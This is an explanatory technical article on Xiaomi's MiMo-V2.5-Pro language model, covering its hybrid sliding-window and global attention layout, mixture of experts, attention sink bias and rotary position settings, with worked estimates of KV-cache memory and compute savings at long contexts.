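# The hybrid attention and multi-token prediction architecture of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro

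## What is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and why is a long context expensive?

MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a large language model that Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, released in April 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and run it on their own machines. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* model card, it has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The model's context is all the tokens it can take into account when it produces the next one. It can hold about a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

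Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.5-Pro mainly for agents, programs in which a language model works through a long job by calling tools such as a compiler or a search engine. The output of each call goes back into the context. In one demonstration, Xiaomi had the model write a complete compiler for a small teaching language, which took 672 tool calls and 4.3 hours. The context grows quickly in work like this, and storing and rereading it takes a lot of memory and time. Two parts of the architecture help with this. Sixty of the model's 70 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, while the other ten attend to the whole context. A small added module for multi-token prediction (the MTP module) also drafts several tokens at a time to speed up the output.

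According to its *Model Release* log, Xiaomi opened the model to the public on 23 April 2026 through its API, a paid interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model. The weights followed on 28 April, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. Their MIT licence lets anyone use them commercially or train them further without asking Xiaomi's permission.

The design comes from a smaller model, MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in December 2025 and described a month later in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active per token. That report contains Xiaomi's detailed experiments on the architecture. For V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi published only a model card and engineering posts, so results measured on the small model may not hold for the large one. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro in March 2026 and gave its size as over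 a trillion parameters, with 42 billion active. V2.5-Pro replaced it five weeks later at the same scale. MiMo-V2.6-Pro followed in September, as reported in TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). V2.6-Pro takes images and sound as well as text, but according to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), it has the same parameter counts as V2.5-Pro and the same 70 layers, 60 with the short window and ten without. According to the schedule in its *Model Deprecation* notice, Xiaomi rerouted V2.5-Pro API requests to V2.6-Pro and withdrew V2.5-Pro from the API a week later, on 21 October 2026, though people who downloaded the weights can still run it.

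### Attention and the KV cache

V2.5-Pro is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. It looks up a vector (a list of 6,144 numbers) for each input token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector first with an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then with a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token using those scores.

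Attention is where the length of the context comes in. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. A filing cabinet is a fair comparison: the key is the label on a folder, the value is what the folder contains, and the query is the search term. To find out how much token j matters to token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by the square root of d, the number of entries in each:

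aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

In V2.5-Pro, d is 192. The division keeps the scores from swelling just because the vectors are long. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(aᵢₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every token m that token i can attend to, which in ordinary full attention means itself and every token before it. Later tokens are excluded because they don't exist yet when the model is generating text. Suppose token i can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results.

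A layer does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own matrices, so that one head can match a variable name to its definition while another tracks grammar. V2.5-Pro has 128 query heads in each layer. A final matrix merges their outputs into a single vector of 6,144 numbers.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so they stay the same as the model writes more. The software stores them in the KV cache, which avoids a great deal of repeated computation. As *All About Transformer Inference* describes, each new token passes through the model once, attends to the cache, and adds its own key and value to it. Old queries aren't stored because later tokens don't use them.

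The memory needed for the cache grows with the number of key and value heads. If each of 128 query heads had its own keys and values, every token would add 128 keys and 128 values to the cache in every layer. V2.5-Pro reduces this with grouped-query attention, introduced in *GQA* (2023), which divides the query heads into groups that each share one key head and one value head. A single group would shrink the cache the most, but *GQA* treats that as too severe a cut for large models and recommends an intermediate number of groups. V2.5-Pro has eight groups of 16 query heads. A key has 192 entries and a value has 128, so each token adds 8 × (192 + 128) = 2,560 numbers per layer to the cache, compared with 40,960 without grouping.

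The total size is then a plain product:

cache size = layers × tokens × key-value heads × (key entries + value entries) × bytes per number

*Stream2LLM* (2026) calculates the size of the key-value cache for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 entries each. At 32,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 4 GB for one request. If all 70 layers of V2.5-Pro attended to the whole context, each token would take up 70 × 2,560 = 179,200 numbers, or about 358 kilobytes. A chat of 4,000 tokens would then need only 1.4 GB, but a full context of 1,048,576 tokens would need 376 GB for a single user, even with the sixteenfold saving from grouped queries.

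### Reading the input, writing the output

The model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the input and fills the KV cache. The whole input is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. In decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because it needs each token before it can start the next. Long contexts make both phases expensive, for different reasons.

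In prefill, the problem with a long context is the amount of computation. Each token is compared with every token before it, so an input of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per head in each layer with full attention. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million, a hundredfold increase, raises the number of comparisons ten-thousandfold, from 50 million to 500 billion. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the input length.

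*SweetSpot* (2026), a paper on the energy used to run language models, describes the quadratic term as the dominant computation in prefill. The input length at which this becomes true depends on the model. In the imaginary all-global V2.5-Pro, a new token requires 192 multiplications for the score and 128 for the value for each earlier token, in each of 128 heads in each of 70 layers. That is about 2.9 million multiplications per earlier token. Passing the new token through the 42 billion active parameters takes about 42 billion multiplications, so the two amounts are equal when a token has roughly 14,600 tokens before it. The average token has only half the input before it, so over a whole input, attention becomes the larger part of the computation at around 30,000 tokens. For an input of a million tokens, it would take about 36 times as much computation as everything else.

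Decoding involves far less arithmetic per step, and the limit is usually how fast the chip can fetch numbers from memory. To write one token, the chip has to read every weight the token passes through, plus the request's entire KV cache. Most of V2.5-Pro's weights are in FP8, a format that takes one byte per number. For a single token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform roughly 300 operations in 16-bit arithmetic in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle for most of the step.

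Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* derives a speed limit from this. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes 24 milliseconds. If every token requires one full read, the chip cannot generate more than about 42 tokens per second, however fast it computes.

The usual way around this is batching. The software decodes many users' requests together, so that a weight, once fetched, serves all of them. But each request has its own KV cache, and nobody else's request can use it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* makes this point in general terms: *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds attention during decoding limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, on essentially all current chips. Grouped-query attention eases the problem a little, because in V2.5-Pro each stored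 number serves 16 query heads. With two-byte numbers that makes 16 operations per byte. It is eight times better than two, and still nowhere near 300. (The MTP module goes at the same bottleneck from another side: when the model checks several drafted tokens of one request in a single pass, they can all share one reading of the cache.)

So the cache takes up memory, and the chip also has to reread it for every token. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of CodeLlama-2-7B, a small model that needs 50 GB for its cache at a context of 100,000 tokens and 14 GB for its weights. V2.5-Pro is much larger and, for one request, reads around 50 GB of weights per token (most of the active parameters take one byte, some take two). If every layer used full attention, the cache would take longer to overtake the weights than in the small model, passing 50 GB at about 140,000 tokens. At the full million, the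 model would read 376 GB of cache for each new token, more than seven times the weights it reads.

Since prefill strains the arithmetic units and decoding strains the memory, some services run the two on separate machines. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how serving systems handle the cache, warns that the benefit depends on the mix of requests, the cost of moving data between machines and the scale of the system. Separating the two also doesn't shrink the cache. That requires storing fewer numbers per token, using fewer bytes for each number, or discarding the cache entries of older tokens in some layers, as V2.5-Pro does in its short-window layers.

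### A trillion parameters, 42 billion at a time

Attention is why a long context takes so much compute and memory, but almost all of the model's trillion parameters are in the feed-forward step. In a "dense" transformer, every token goes through the same large feed-forward network in each layer. V2.5-Pro does this only in its first layer, as does V2-Flash. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says the dense first layer is meant to stabilise what the early part of the network learns.

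The other 69 layers use a mixture of experts. Each has 384 smaller networks in parallel, called experts, and a router, which is a matrix that gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer sends the token through the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. The next token may go to a different eight. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts; they and the router learn together during training. A mixture of experts lets a model store far more parameters than it has to compute with for any one token.

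The dimensions in the model card are enough to calculate both headline numbers. Each expert has three matrices. Two of them each reduce the token's 6,144 numbers to 2,048, the expert combines the two results entry by entry, and the third matrix expands the combined result back to 6,144. That makes 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 37.7 million parameters per expert. With 384 experts in each of 69 layers, the model has 26,496 experts, which together hold 1.0002 trillion parameters.

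The attention matrices in one layer are of very unequal size:

- queries: 6,144 × 128 heads × 192 ≈ 151.0 million
- keys: 6,144 × 8 heads × 192 ≈ 9.4 million
- values: 6,144 × 8 heads × 128 ≈ 6.3 million
- output: 128 heads × 128 × 6,144 ≈ 100.7 million

They add up to 267.4 million per layer and 18.7 billion over 70 layers. The first layer's dense network has 302 million parameters, with 16,384 numbers in the middle compared with an expert's 2,048. The vocabulary has 152,576 entries. V2.5-Pro uses one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn vectors into scores for tokens, and each has 937 million parameters. The routers have comparatively few parameters.

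| Part of the model | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 69 layers | 1,000.19 | 20.84 |
| Attention, 70 layers | 18.72 | 18.72 |
| Vocabulary matrices | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Dense network, first layer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Routers | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | about 1,021 | about 41.9 |

Both totals match Xiaomi's figures, but the active-parameter total does so only if it includes both the input and output vocabulary matrices. Including the input matrix is a little generous, because the model turns a token into a vector by looking up one row, not by multiplying by the whole matrix. Without the input matrix, the active count is 41.0 billion.

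Experts make up 98 percent of what the model stores but only half of what it uses for each token. Attention makes up less than 2 percent of what it stores but 45 percent of what it uses, and that 45 percent doesn't include any work on the context itself.

A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory, because any expert may be needed at any moment and so all of them must stay in memory. It also makes batching less effective. If the routers spread tokens evenly, a batch of 64 requests will use about three quarters of the experts in a layer at each step, and each of those experts will process only one or two tokens, whereas a dense network would process all 64 with the same weights.

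The *MiMo V2.5 Pro* guide from vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, lists eight Nvidia H200 chips as the hardware for the model. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight have 1,128 GB. The weights take up about 1,030 GB, leaving less than 100 GB for the KV caches of all users and everything else the software needs. The all-global version would need 376 GB for the KV cache of one long request. Storing the cache in FP8 would halve that to 188 GB, which still would not fit.

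The table below compares the specifications of V2.5-Pro and V2-Flash. Global layers attend to every earlier token, while sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent 128. Post-training for both models ended with distillation from specialist teacher models.

| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total / active | 1.02T / 42B | 309B / 15B |
| Layers | 70 | 48 |
| Sliding-window / global layers | 60 / 10 | 39 / 9 |
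| Window | 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Vector size (hidden size) | 6,144 | 4,096 |
| Query heads per layer | 128 | 64 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 in sliding-window layers, 4 in global layers |
| Entries per key / value | 192 / 128 | 192 / 128 |
| Experts per layer, total / active | 384 / 8 | 256 / 8 |
| MTP layers | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum context | 1M tokens | 256K tokens |
| Pre-training data | 27T tokens | 27T tokens |
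| Precision | FP8, mixed | FP8, mixed |

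## How do the sliding-window and global layers divide the work?

A sliding-window layer in V2.5-Pro computes queries, keys and values exactly as a global layer does. The difference is that each token attends only to itself and the 127 tokens before it. The software enforces this with a mask, a grid of numbers that it adds to the attention scores before the softmax. Sebastian Raschka's *sliding window attention*, an online explainer, gives the mask for a window of W positions:

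Mᵢⱼ = 0 if 0 ≤ i − j < W, and −∞ otherwise

Adding 0 leaves the score between tokens i and j as it was. Adding −∞ turns its exponential into zero, so token j gets no weight at all. With W = 128, token 1,000 can draw on tokens 873 to 1,000 and nothing else. A global layer has a mask too, but only to exclude later tokens. (Some programs don't count the current token as part of the window, Raschka warns, so the boundary can be off by one.)

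The window moves with the token, so each token can attend to the 127 tokens before it, or to all of the preceding tokens if there are fewer than 127. Fixed blocks of 128 tokens would leave the first token of each block with nothing before it to attend to, even in the middle of a sentence.

Once a token is more than 127 positions back, a sliding-window layer never uses its key and value again, so the software can delete them. This works only because Xiaomi trained the model with the sliding-window mask in place. As Raschka points out, deleting old cache entries from a model trained with full attention changes its output.

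### The order of the layers

V2.5-Pro begins and ends with a global layer. Counting from 1, layers 1, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56, 63 and 70 are global, and the other 60 are sliding-window layers. Of the nine gaps between global layers, the first and the last two contain six sliding-window layers each, and the other six contain seven each.

This layer order explains most of a discrepancy in Xiaomi's figures. The V2.5-Pro model card lists a hybrid ratio of 6:1, but when Xiaomi announced V2-Pro, which has the same parameter counts, it said it had raised the ratio from V2-Flash's 5:1 to 7:1. Either number would be defensible for V2.5-Pro, because it has six sliding-window layers for every global layer overall and seven between most consecutive global layers.

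Xiaomi labels V2-Flash 5:1 because five sliding-window layers usually separate one global layer from the next. The model has 39 sliding-window layers and nine global ones, an overall ratio of 4.3 to 1. They are arranged in eight blocks of five sliding-window layers followed by a global layer, except that the model's first layer is global instead of sliding-window. Counted the same way as V2-Flash, V2.5-Pro would be a 7:1 model. V2-Pro and V2.5-Pro may therefore well have the same layers under different labels, but Xiaomi's announcement of V2-Pro gives only the ratio, which isn't enough to confirm this.

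Layer 1, which has the dense feed-forward network, also uses global attention, where V2-Flash's repeating block would have a sliding window. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says both choices are meant to make early learning more stable, and *MiMo-V2.6* gives the same reason for the later models. Xiaomi's architecture experiments on the V2-Flash design don't test either choice on its own.

Layer 1 may use a dense network because its input vectors come straight from the vocabulary table, where "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. A router would have little information for choosing experts for such a vector, and a dense network needs no router. The layer may use global attention so that every token receives some information from the whole context before the first run of sliding-window layers begins.

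### One token's way through the stack

Suppose V2.5-Pro is working as a coding agent and, at token 500,000, is about to call a function defined around token 20,000.

In layer 1, the newest token can attend to all 500,000 tokens, but their vectors still contain little information beyond which token each one is. A head can find earlier uses of the same name, but it has little information for distinguishing a definition from a passing mention. In layers 2 to 7, the newest token's vector gains information from the line of code around it. The tokens near position 20,000 went through the same layers when the model processed them, so their cached keys and values for layer 8 already reflect the code around them, such as the names of the function's arguments. Layer 8 is global, so a head there can match the newest token's query with one of those keys and bring the value across 480,000 positions in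 a single step. Layers 9 to 15 then combine the retrieved information with the nearby text, and layer 16 can use the result to run another search.

The trained model may not divide the work this neatly, but the layout allows it to. The layout also limits how many long-distance searches the model can do in sequence. If each search depends on the result of the previous one, each needs its own global layer, so one pass through V2.5-Pro can do at most ten in a row, compared with 70 in an all-global model. The model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into the context and continuing from there, as it does when it reasons step by step.

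How much could the sliding-window layers do without the global ones? In one layer, information travels at most 127 positions. In the next, a token can attend to a neighbour 127 positions back, whose vector already contains something from another 127 positions before that. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a paper on sliding-window inference, gives the general rule:

maximum reach = L × (W − 1)

where L is the number of sliding-window layers in a row. Six layers reach 6 × 127 = 762 tokens back, and seven reach 889. Even if all 60 stood in an unbroken row, they would reach only 7,620, less than one percent of the full context. Anything further away has to pass through a global layer.

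The rule gives the maximum distance information can travel, and *Thinking Outside the Box* treats how much of it survives as an open, empirical question. In the extreme case where every head spreads its weight evenly over its window, information from a token 762 positions back can arrive only through six hops of exactly 127 positions, and each hop passes on 1/128 of what it receives. Only 1/128⁶ of the original arrives, or about one part in 4.4 trillion. Trained heads can pass on far more because they can put most of their weight on one token.

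Residual connections also dilute information from distant tokens. Each layer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so most of the vector tends to come from the token itself. If a tenth of each new vector came from the window and the rest from the token's previous vector, information that needed six hops would arrive at a millionth of its original strength.

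MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* combines these two effects in a mathematical argument and concludes that the effective reach stays around the size of one window, however many layers are stacked. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes a reach that favours recent tokens and keeps growing with depth, but much more slowly than the number of layers. Both papers concern stacked windows in general, and neither measured a MiMo model. If their conclusions hold for V2.5-Pro, its sliding-window layers handle the current paragraph or code block, and the global layers have to supply even a variable set 600 tokens earlier, although that distance is well within the sliding-window layers' theoretical reach.

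Xiaomi's engineering post *MiMo-V2.5 Series Inference Full-Link Optimization* says the model needs to connect distant parts of the text to reason well, so a few key layers keep global attention.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* also suggests that a narrow window makes the model learn better. The hypothesis is that a 128-token window forces the sliding-window layers to specialise in local patterns, leaving the global layers to learn everything long-range. With a 512-token window, the sliding-window layers would handle some of the long-range work, but poorly, making the division less clear. Xiaomi inferred this from the benchmark scores of test models with 32 billion parameters, without examining what the individual layers had learned.

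*Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* provides some support for this. It studied a model that combines sliding-window attention with xLSTM layers, which compress everything earlier into a memory of fixed size. Larger windows made the model worse at long contexts because it could rely on the window during training and so learned to use the long-term memory less well. The same tendency appeared in models that alternate short windows with full attention, as V2.5-Pro does. Very small windows also hurt performance on short texts, so narrowing the window helps only up to a point.

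### The attention sink bias

A short window causes a problem with softmax because a head's weights must still add up to one when nothing in the window is relevant. For example, if a head has learned to connect closing brackets with opening ones but the last 128 tokens contain no bracket, it still mixes 128 irrelevant values into the token's vector.

Models with full attention usually learn to work around this in training by putting the surplus weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever they are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) reports that performance collapses when a sliding window moves past them, which would happen at token 129 with a 128-token window. One remedy is to always keep the first four tokens available to attention, along with those in the window.

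V2.5-Pro uses a different remedy, the attention sink bias. Each head in a sliding-window layer has one learned number, called *sink*, which enters the denominator of the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives the formula:

sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / [exp(sink − mᵢ) + Σₜ exp(aᵢₜ − mᵢ)]

mᵢ = the largest of sink and all the scores aᵢₜ

The scores aᵢⱼ and weights sᵢⱼ are those of ordinary attention, and the sum runs over every token t in the window. The term mᵢ serves only to prevent overflow. The software computes the softmax in a 32-bit format, which can't hold a number as large as exp(100), and subtracting the largest score keeps every exponential at or below 1. The subtraction divides the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the result doesn't change.

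The exp(sink) term makes the denominator larger, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than one. The remainder goes to the sink, which has no value vector and so adds nothing to the output.

If all 128 keys in a full window have a score of 0, each exponential is 1 and they sum to 128. With a sink of 0, exp(sink) is also 1, so the tokens get 128/129 of the weight, or 99 percent. With a sink of 5, exp(sink) is about 148, so the tokens get 128/276, or 46 percent, and the head's output shrinks by more than half.

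Now let one key match well and score 8 while the other 127 stay at 0. Its exponential is 2,981. With the same sink of 5, the matching token gets 92 percent of the weight and the sink less than 5 percent. The sink itself hasn't changed, since it is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the text. It simply counts for little next to a high score. One can also read the formula as ordinary softmax followed by a volume control:

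output with sink = g × output without sink, where g = Σₜ exp(aᵢₜ) / [exp(sink) + Σₜ exp(aᵢₜ)]

In the three cases above, g is 0.99, 0.46 and 0.95. A very negative sink brings g to 1 and gives back ordinary softmax.

The V2-Flash report introduces the sink as part of every attention head, but the models' software uses it only in some layers. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.mimo_v2_flash.modeling_mimo_v2_flash*, which documents a version of V2-Flash that runs on NVIDIA's training software, puts the learned sink in the sliding-window layers and ordinary softmax in the global ones. V2.5-Pro has the same arrangement. Its 60 sliding-window layers have 128 heads each, so the model has 7,680 sink values among its 1.02 trillion parameters. In Xiaomi's tests on the 32-billion-parameter models, the hybrid design scored worse than full attention on most general benchmarks without the sinks, but caught up when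 they were added.

Xiaomi doesn't explain why the global layers have no fixed sink. One likely reason is that they can always attend to the first tokens of the text, so they can use those as sinks in the usual way. Another is that a fixed sink would lose influence in a global layer as the text gets longer. With a million keys at score 0, a sink of 5 would take about 0.01 percent of the weight. In a sliding-window layer, the sum in the denominator never has more than 128 terms, so the sink keeps its influence however long the text gets.

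V2.5-Pro's attention also differs from the published V2-Flash formula in that both types of layer multiply every value by 0.612 before using it. This constant could be part of the learned value matrix, so it doesn't affect what a layer can compute, though it may help keep the numbers in a convenient range.

### How a layer knows the distance between tokens

Apart from the mask, the attention scores described so far don't depend on a token's position, so a head couldn't distinguish the previous word from the same word 100 tokens earlier. Like most current models, V2.5-Pro solves this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

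RoPE applies to the first 64 of the 192 entries in each query and key, as in V2-Flash. The software groups them into 32 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position p, it rotates pair number k, with k running from 0 to 31, by

angle = p × b^(−k/32)

where b is a constant called the base. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. Each following pair turns more slowly, much like the hands of a clock. When the layer takes the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key, only the difference between their angles matters, and this depends on the distance i − j. Tokens 1,000 and 990 stand in the same relation as tokens 500 and 490.

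The other 128 entries don't rotate. A dot product is a sum, so the score has two parts:

aᵢⱼ = (rotated part, 64 entries + unrotated part, 128 entries) / √192

The unrotated part compares content alone, so it gives the same result whether the matching token is ten positions back or 900,000. This helps a global layer find a definition anywhere in a large body of code. A head that tracks the previous word can rely on the rotated part. Xiaomi's V2-Flash report gives the number 64 but doesn't explain the choice of this split.

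The two types of layer have different bases, because they deal with very different distances.

| V2.5-Pro | Sliding-window layers | Global layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base b | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Longest distance between two tokens | 127 | 1,048,575 |
| Full turn of the slowest pair | about 47,000 tokens | about 38 million tokens |
| Pairs that complete a turn within the longest distance | 11 of 32 | 24 of 32 |

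With a base of 10,000 in the global layers, every pair would make at least 22 full turns over the whole context. Even the slowest pair would have nearly the same angle for a token 1,000 positions back as for one 48,000 back. With a base of 10 million, eight pairs never complete a full turn, so their angles can be used to distinguish near tokens from far ones across the whole context.

A sliding window has the opposite problem. A pair that needs millions of tokens for a full turn barely rotates over 127 tokens, so it carries almost no information about order. If the sliding-window layers used the larger base, only six pairs would complete a turn inside the window, instead of 11.

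The sliding-window layers only span distances of up to 127 positions, so their RoPE base can stay the same as the context grows. According to NVIDIA, V2-Flash uses a base of 10,000 in its sliding-window layers and 5 million in its global ones. V2.5-Pro, which has four times the maximum context, uses the same sliding-window base but doubles the global base to 10 million.

### Where the design comes from

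Xiaomi built this architecture from parts others had developed. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* traces the sliding window to a 2020 paper by Beltagy and colleagues, who used it in Longformer, a transformer for long documents. Mixing local and global layers in one model is about as old. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper and Google's Gemma models among its predecessors.

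According to Raschka, Gemma 2 alternated local and global layers one to one, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 moved to five local layers per global layer and reduced the window to 1,024 tokens. V2-Flash uses the same five-to-one ratio with a window of 128 tokens. The separate rotary bases also follow Gemma 3's pattern, according to NVIDIA.

Google's results didn't clearly support going as far as Xiaomi did. Google found that Gemma 3's sparser layout had little effect on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Raschka cautions that this doesn't guarantee exact retrieval from far back in the context. Xiaomi cites the Gemma 3 report as evidence that very small windows or very few global layers can substantially hurt performance, especially on long inputs. It attributes its different result to the learned sink, for which V2-Flash follows the design of gpt-oss, the open-weight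 models that OpenAI released in 2025.

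## How much memory and computation does the hybrid design save?

With a long context, V2.5-Pro's KV cache is almost seven times smaller than it would be if all 70 layers used global attention. The saving in computation is smaller and depends much more on input length, because most of the computation for a short input is outside attention. Both savings can be estimated from the model's published dimensions.

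### The size of the cache

Each token adds 2,560 numbers to the cache in every layer, global or sliding-window, which is 5,120 bytes in a 16-bit format. The two types of layer differ only in how many tokens they keep. At the full 1,048,576 tokens, this gives:

- 70 global layers: 70 × 1,048,576 × 5,120 bytes ≈ 376 GB
- 10 global layers: 10 × 1,048,576 × 5,120 bytes ≈ 54 GB
- 60 sliding-window layers: 60 × 128 × 5,120 bytes ≈ 39 MB

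The 60 windows together take up less than a thousandth of V2.5-Pro's cache. A single global layer takes up 137 times as much as all 60 windows combined.

The bytes cancel when one size is divided by the other, so for a context of L tokens (at least 128) the saving is:

saving = 70L / (10L + 60 × 128) = 7 × L / (L + 768)

The second form shows that the saving approaches 7× as the context grows but never reaches it, because the windows always take up some space. At 768 tokens, the ten global layers hold exactly as much as the 60 windows, so the saving is already 3.5×, half the maximum.

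| Context (tokens) | Cache if all 70 layers were global | Cache of V2.5-Pro | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 46 MB | 46 MB | 1× |
| 1,024 | 367 MB | 92 MB | 4× |
| 8,192 | 2.9 GB | 0.46 GB | 6.4× |
| 32,768 | 11.7 GB | 1.7 GB | 6.8× |
| 131,072 | 47 GB | 6.8 GB | 6.96× |
| 1,048,576 | 376 GB | 54 GB | 6.99× |

So the "nearly 7x" saving on Xiaomi's model card is right for any context beyond about 10,000 tokens. Storing the cache in FP8 would halve both sizes in every row, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

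The weights leave a little under 100 GB of memory free on eight H200 chips. In that space, a version with global attention in every layer could serve at most two requests of 131,072 tokens at a time. V2.5-Pro could serve 14 requests of that length, or one request of a million tokens.

Real services need somewhat more memory than this. Raschka points out in *kv cache calculations* that such counts leave out padding, buffers and the program's storage layout. The counts are also correct only if the software deletes keys and values once they leave the window, which takes a good deal of engineering. Without deletion, every token adds 358 kilobytes to V2.5-Pro's cache, as in the all-global version, instead of 51 kilobytes for each token beyond the first 128.

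The factor of seven doesn't apply to V2-Flash, because its global layers have four key-value heads and its sliding-window layers have eight. By Raschka's count, each token produces 222,720 bytes of cache across the 48 layers, but only the 23,040 bytes from the nine global layers stay in the cache permanently. The hybrid design can therefore shrink the cache by at most 9.7× compared with keeping every layer's entries, or 5.3× compared with a model of 48 global layers with four key-value heads each.

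### The amount of computation

If all 70 layers were global, attention would take about 2.9 million multiplications and as many additions for every token in the context, or 5.73 million operations. V2.5-Pro's ten global layers take 0.82 million operations per token in the context. Its other 60 layers add a constant 630 million operations in total once their attention windows are full.

Attention by itself therefore shrinks by the same factor as the cache. But passing the new token through the active parameters still costs about 84 billion operations, whether the context is a sentence or a library:

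all-global: 84 billion + 5.73 million × L

V2.5-Pro: 84 billion + 0.63 billion + 0.82 million × L

| Context (tokens) | All-global, billions of operations per token | V2.5-Pro, billions of operations per token | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90 | 85 | 1.05× |
| 8,192 | 131 | 91 | 1.4× |
| 32,768 | 272 | 111 | 2.4× |
| 131,072 | 836 | 192 | 4.4× |
| 1,048,576 | 6,097 | 944 | 6.5× |

At 8,192 tokens, the hybrid design has already achieved most of its saving in memory and very little of its saving in computation.

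The table gives the computation for one token with L tokens in its context. When the model processes a whole input in prefill, the average token has only half the input before it, so the saving is smaller, at about 1.2× for an input of 8,192 tokens, 1.8× for 32,768 and 6× for a million. Eight H100 chips running at their full 16-bit speed would need almost seven minutes to process a million tokens with the all-global version, and a little over one minute with V2.5-Pro. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so both times would be longer.

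These estimates count only the matrix arithmetic. They leave out the softmax, the traffic between chips and the MTP module, and they assume the software skips tokens outside the window instead of computing their scores and masking them. The all-global model is hypothetical, and a real one might use fewer heads or a more compact cache.

The weakest assumption is that all operations take equally long. Data-centre chips can do FP8 arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and most of V2.5-Pro's weights are in FP8, while attention usually runs in 16 bits. If each of the 84 billion operations on the weights took half as long as an attention operation, the saving at 32,768 tokens would be 3.3× instead of 2.4×.

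Decoding needs a separate estimate, based on the bytes the chip has to read. For a single request at a million tokens, the hybrid design cuts the weights and cache read per token from 426 GB to 104 GB, a 4.1× reduction. At 32,768 tokens, it cuts them from 62 GB to 52 GB, or 1.2×. In larger batches, requests share some of the weights, which brings the long-context reduction closer to 7×.

### Attention still grows with the context

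It is easy to conclude from all this that V2.5-Pro has escaped the quadratic cost of attention. Xiaomi's own wording encourages the idea. In *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), its MiMo team writes that the hybrid structure in theory brings attention down to "near-linear" complexity. That is true of the 60 sliding-window layers, but in the ten global layers every token still attends to every token before it. For an input of n tokens, the number of comparisons per head, added up over all layers, is roughly:

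10 × n²/2 + 60 × 128 × n

The first term is quadratic, and it overtakes the second at 1,536 tokens. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million multiplies the comparisons by almost 99, compared with 100 in an all-global model. The hybrid design makes the quadratic term seven times smaller but doesn't remove it. In V2.5-Pro, attention takes as many operations as the rest of the network once a token has around 102,000 tokens before it, compared with 14,600 in the all-global version. With a full context, attention makes up 91 percent of the operations per token.

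Xiaomi also argues that because six-sevenths of the layers use windowed attention, total compute falls to about a seventh and prefill compute falls in proportion. This holds only for attention compute, which is what the accompanying chart plots. Xiaomi later acknowledges that some overhead doesn't depend on sequence length and that the gains on short sequences are marginal.

### What Xiaomi measured

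Xiaomi's servers read long inputs in chunks, and for each chunk the model attends to the cache of everything before it, so later chunks take longer. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* plots prefill speed for 16,000-token chunks against the number of tokens already in the cache, relative to the speed with an almost empty cache. With a million tokens in the cache, the relative speed is about 0.12, so the same chunk takes more than eight times as long.

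The operation counts predict something close to this. Without a prefix, a token in the chunk has about 8,000 tokens before it on average and takes 91 billion operations. With a million-token prefix, it takes about 910 billion, so the speed should drop to 0.10 of its value without a prefix. For the all-global version, the same calculation gives 0.02.

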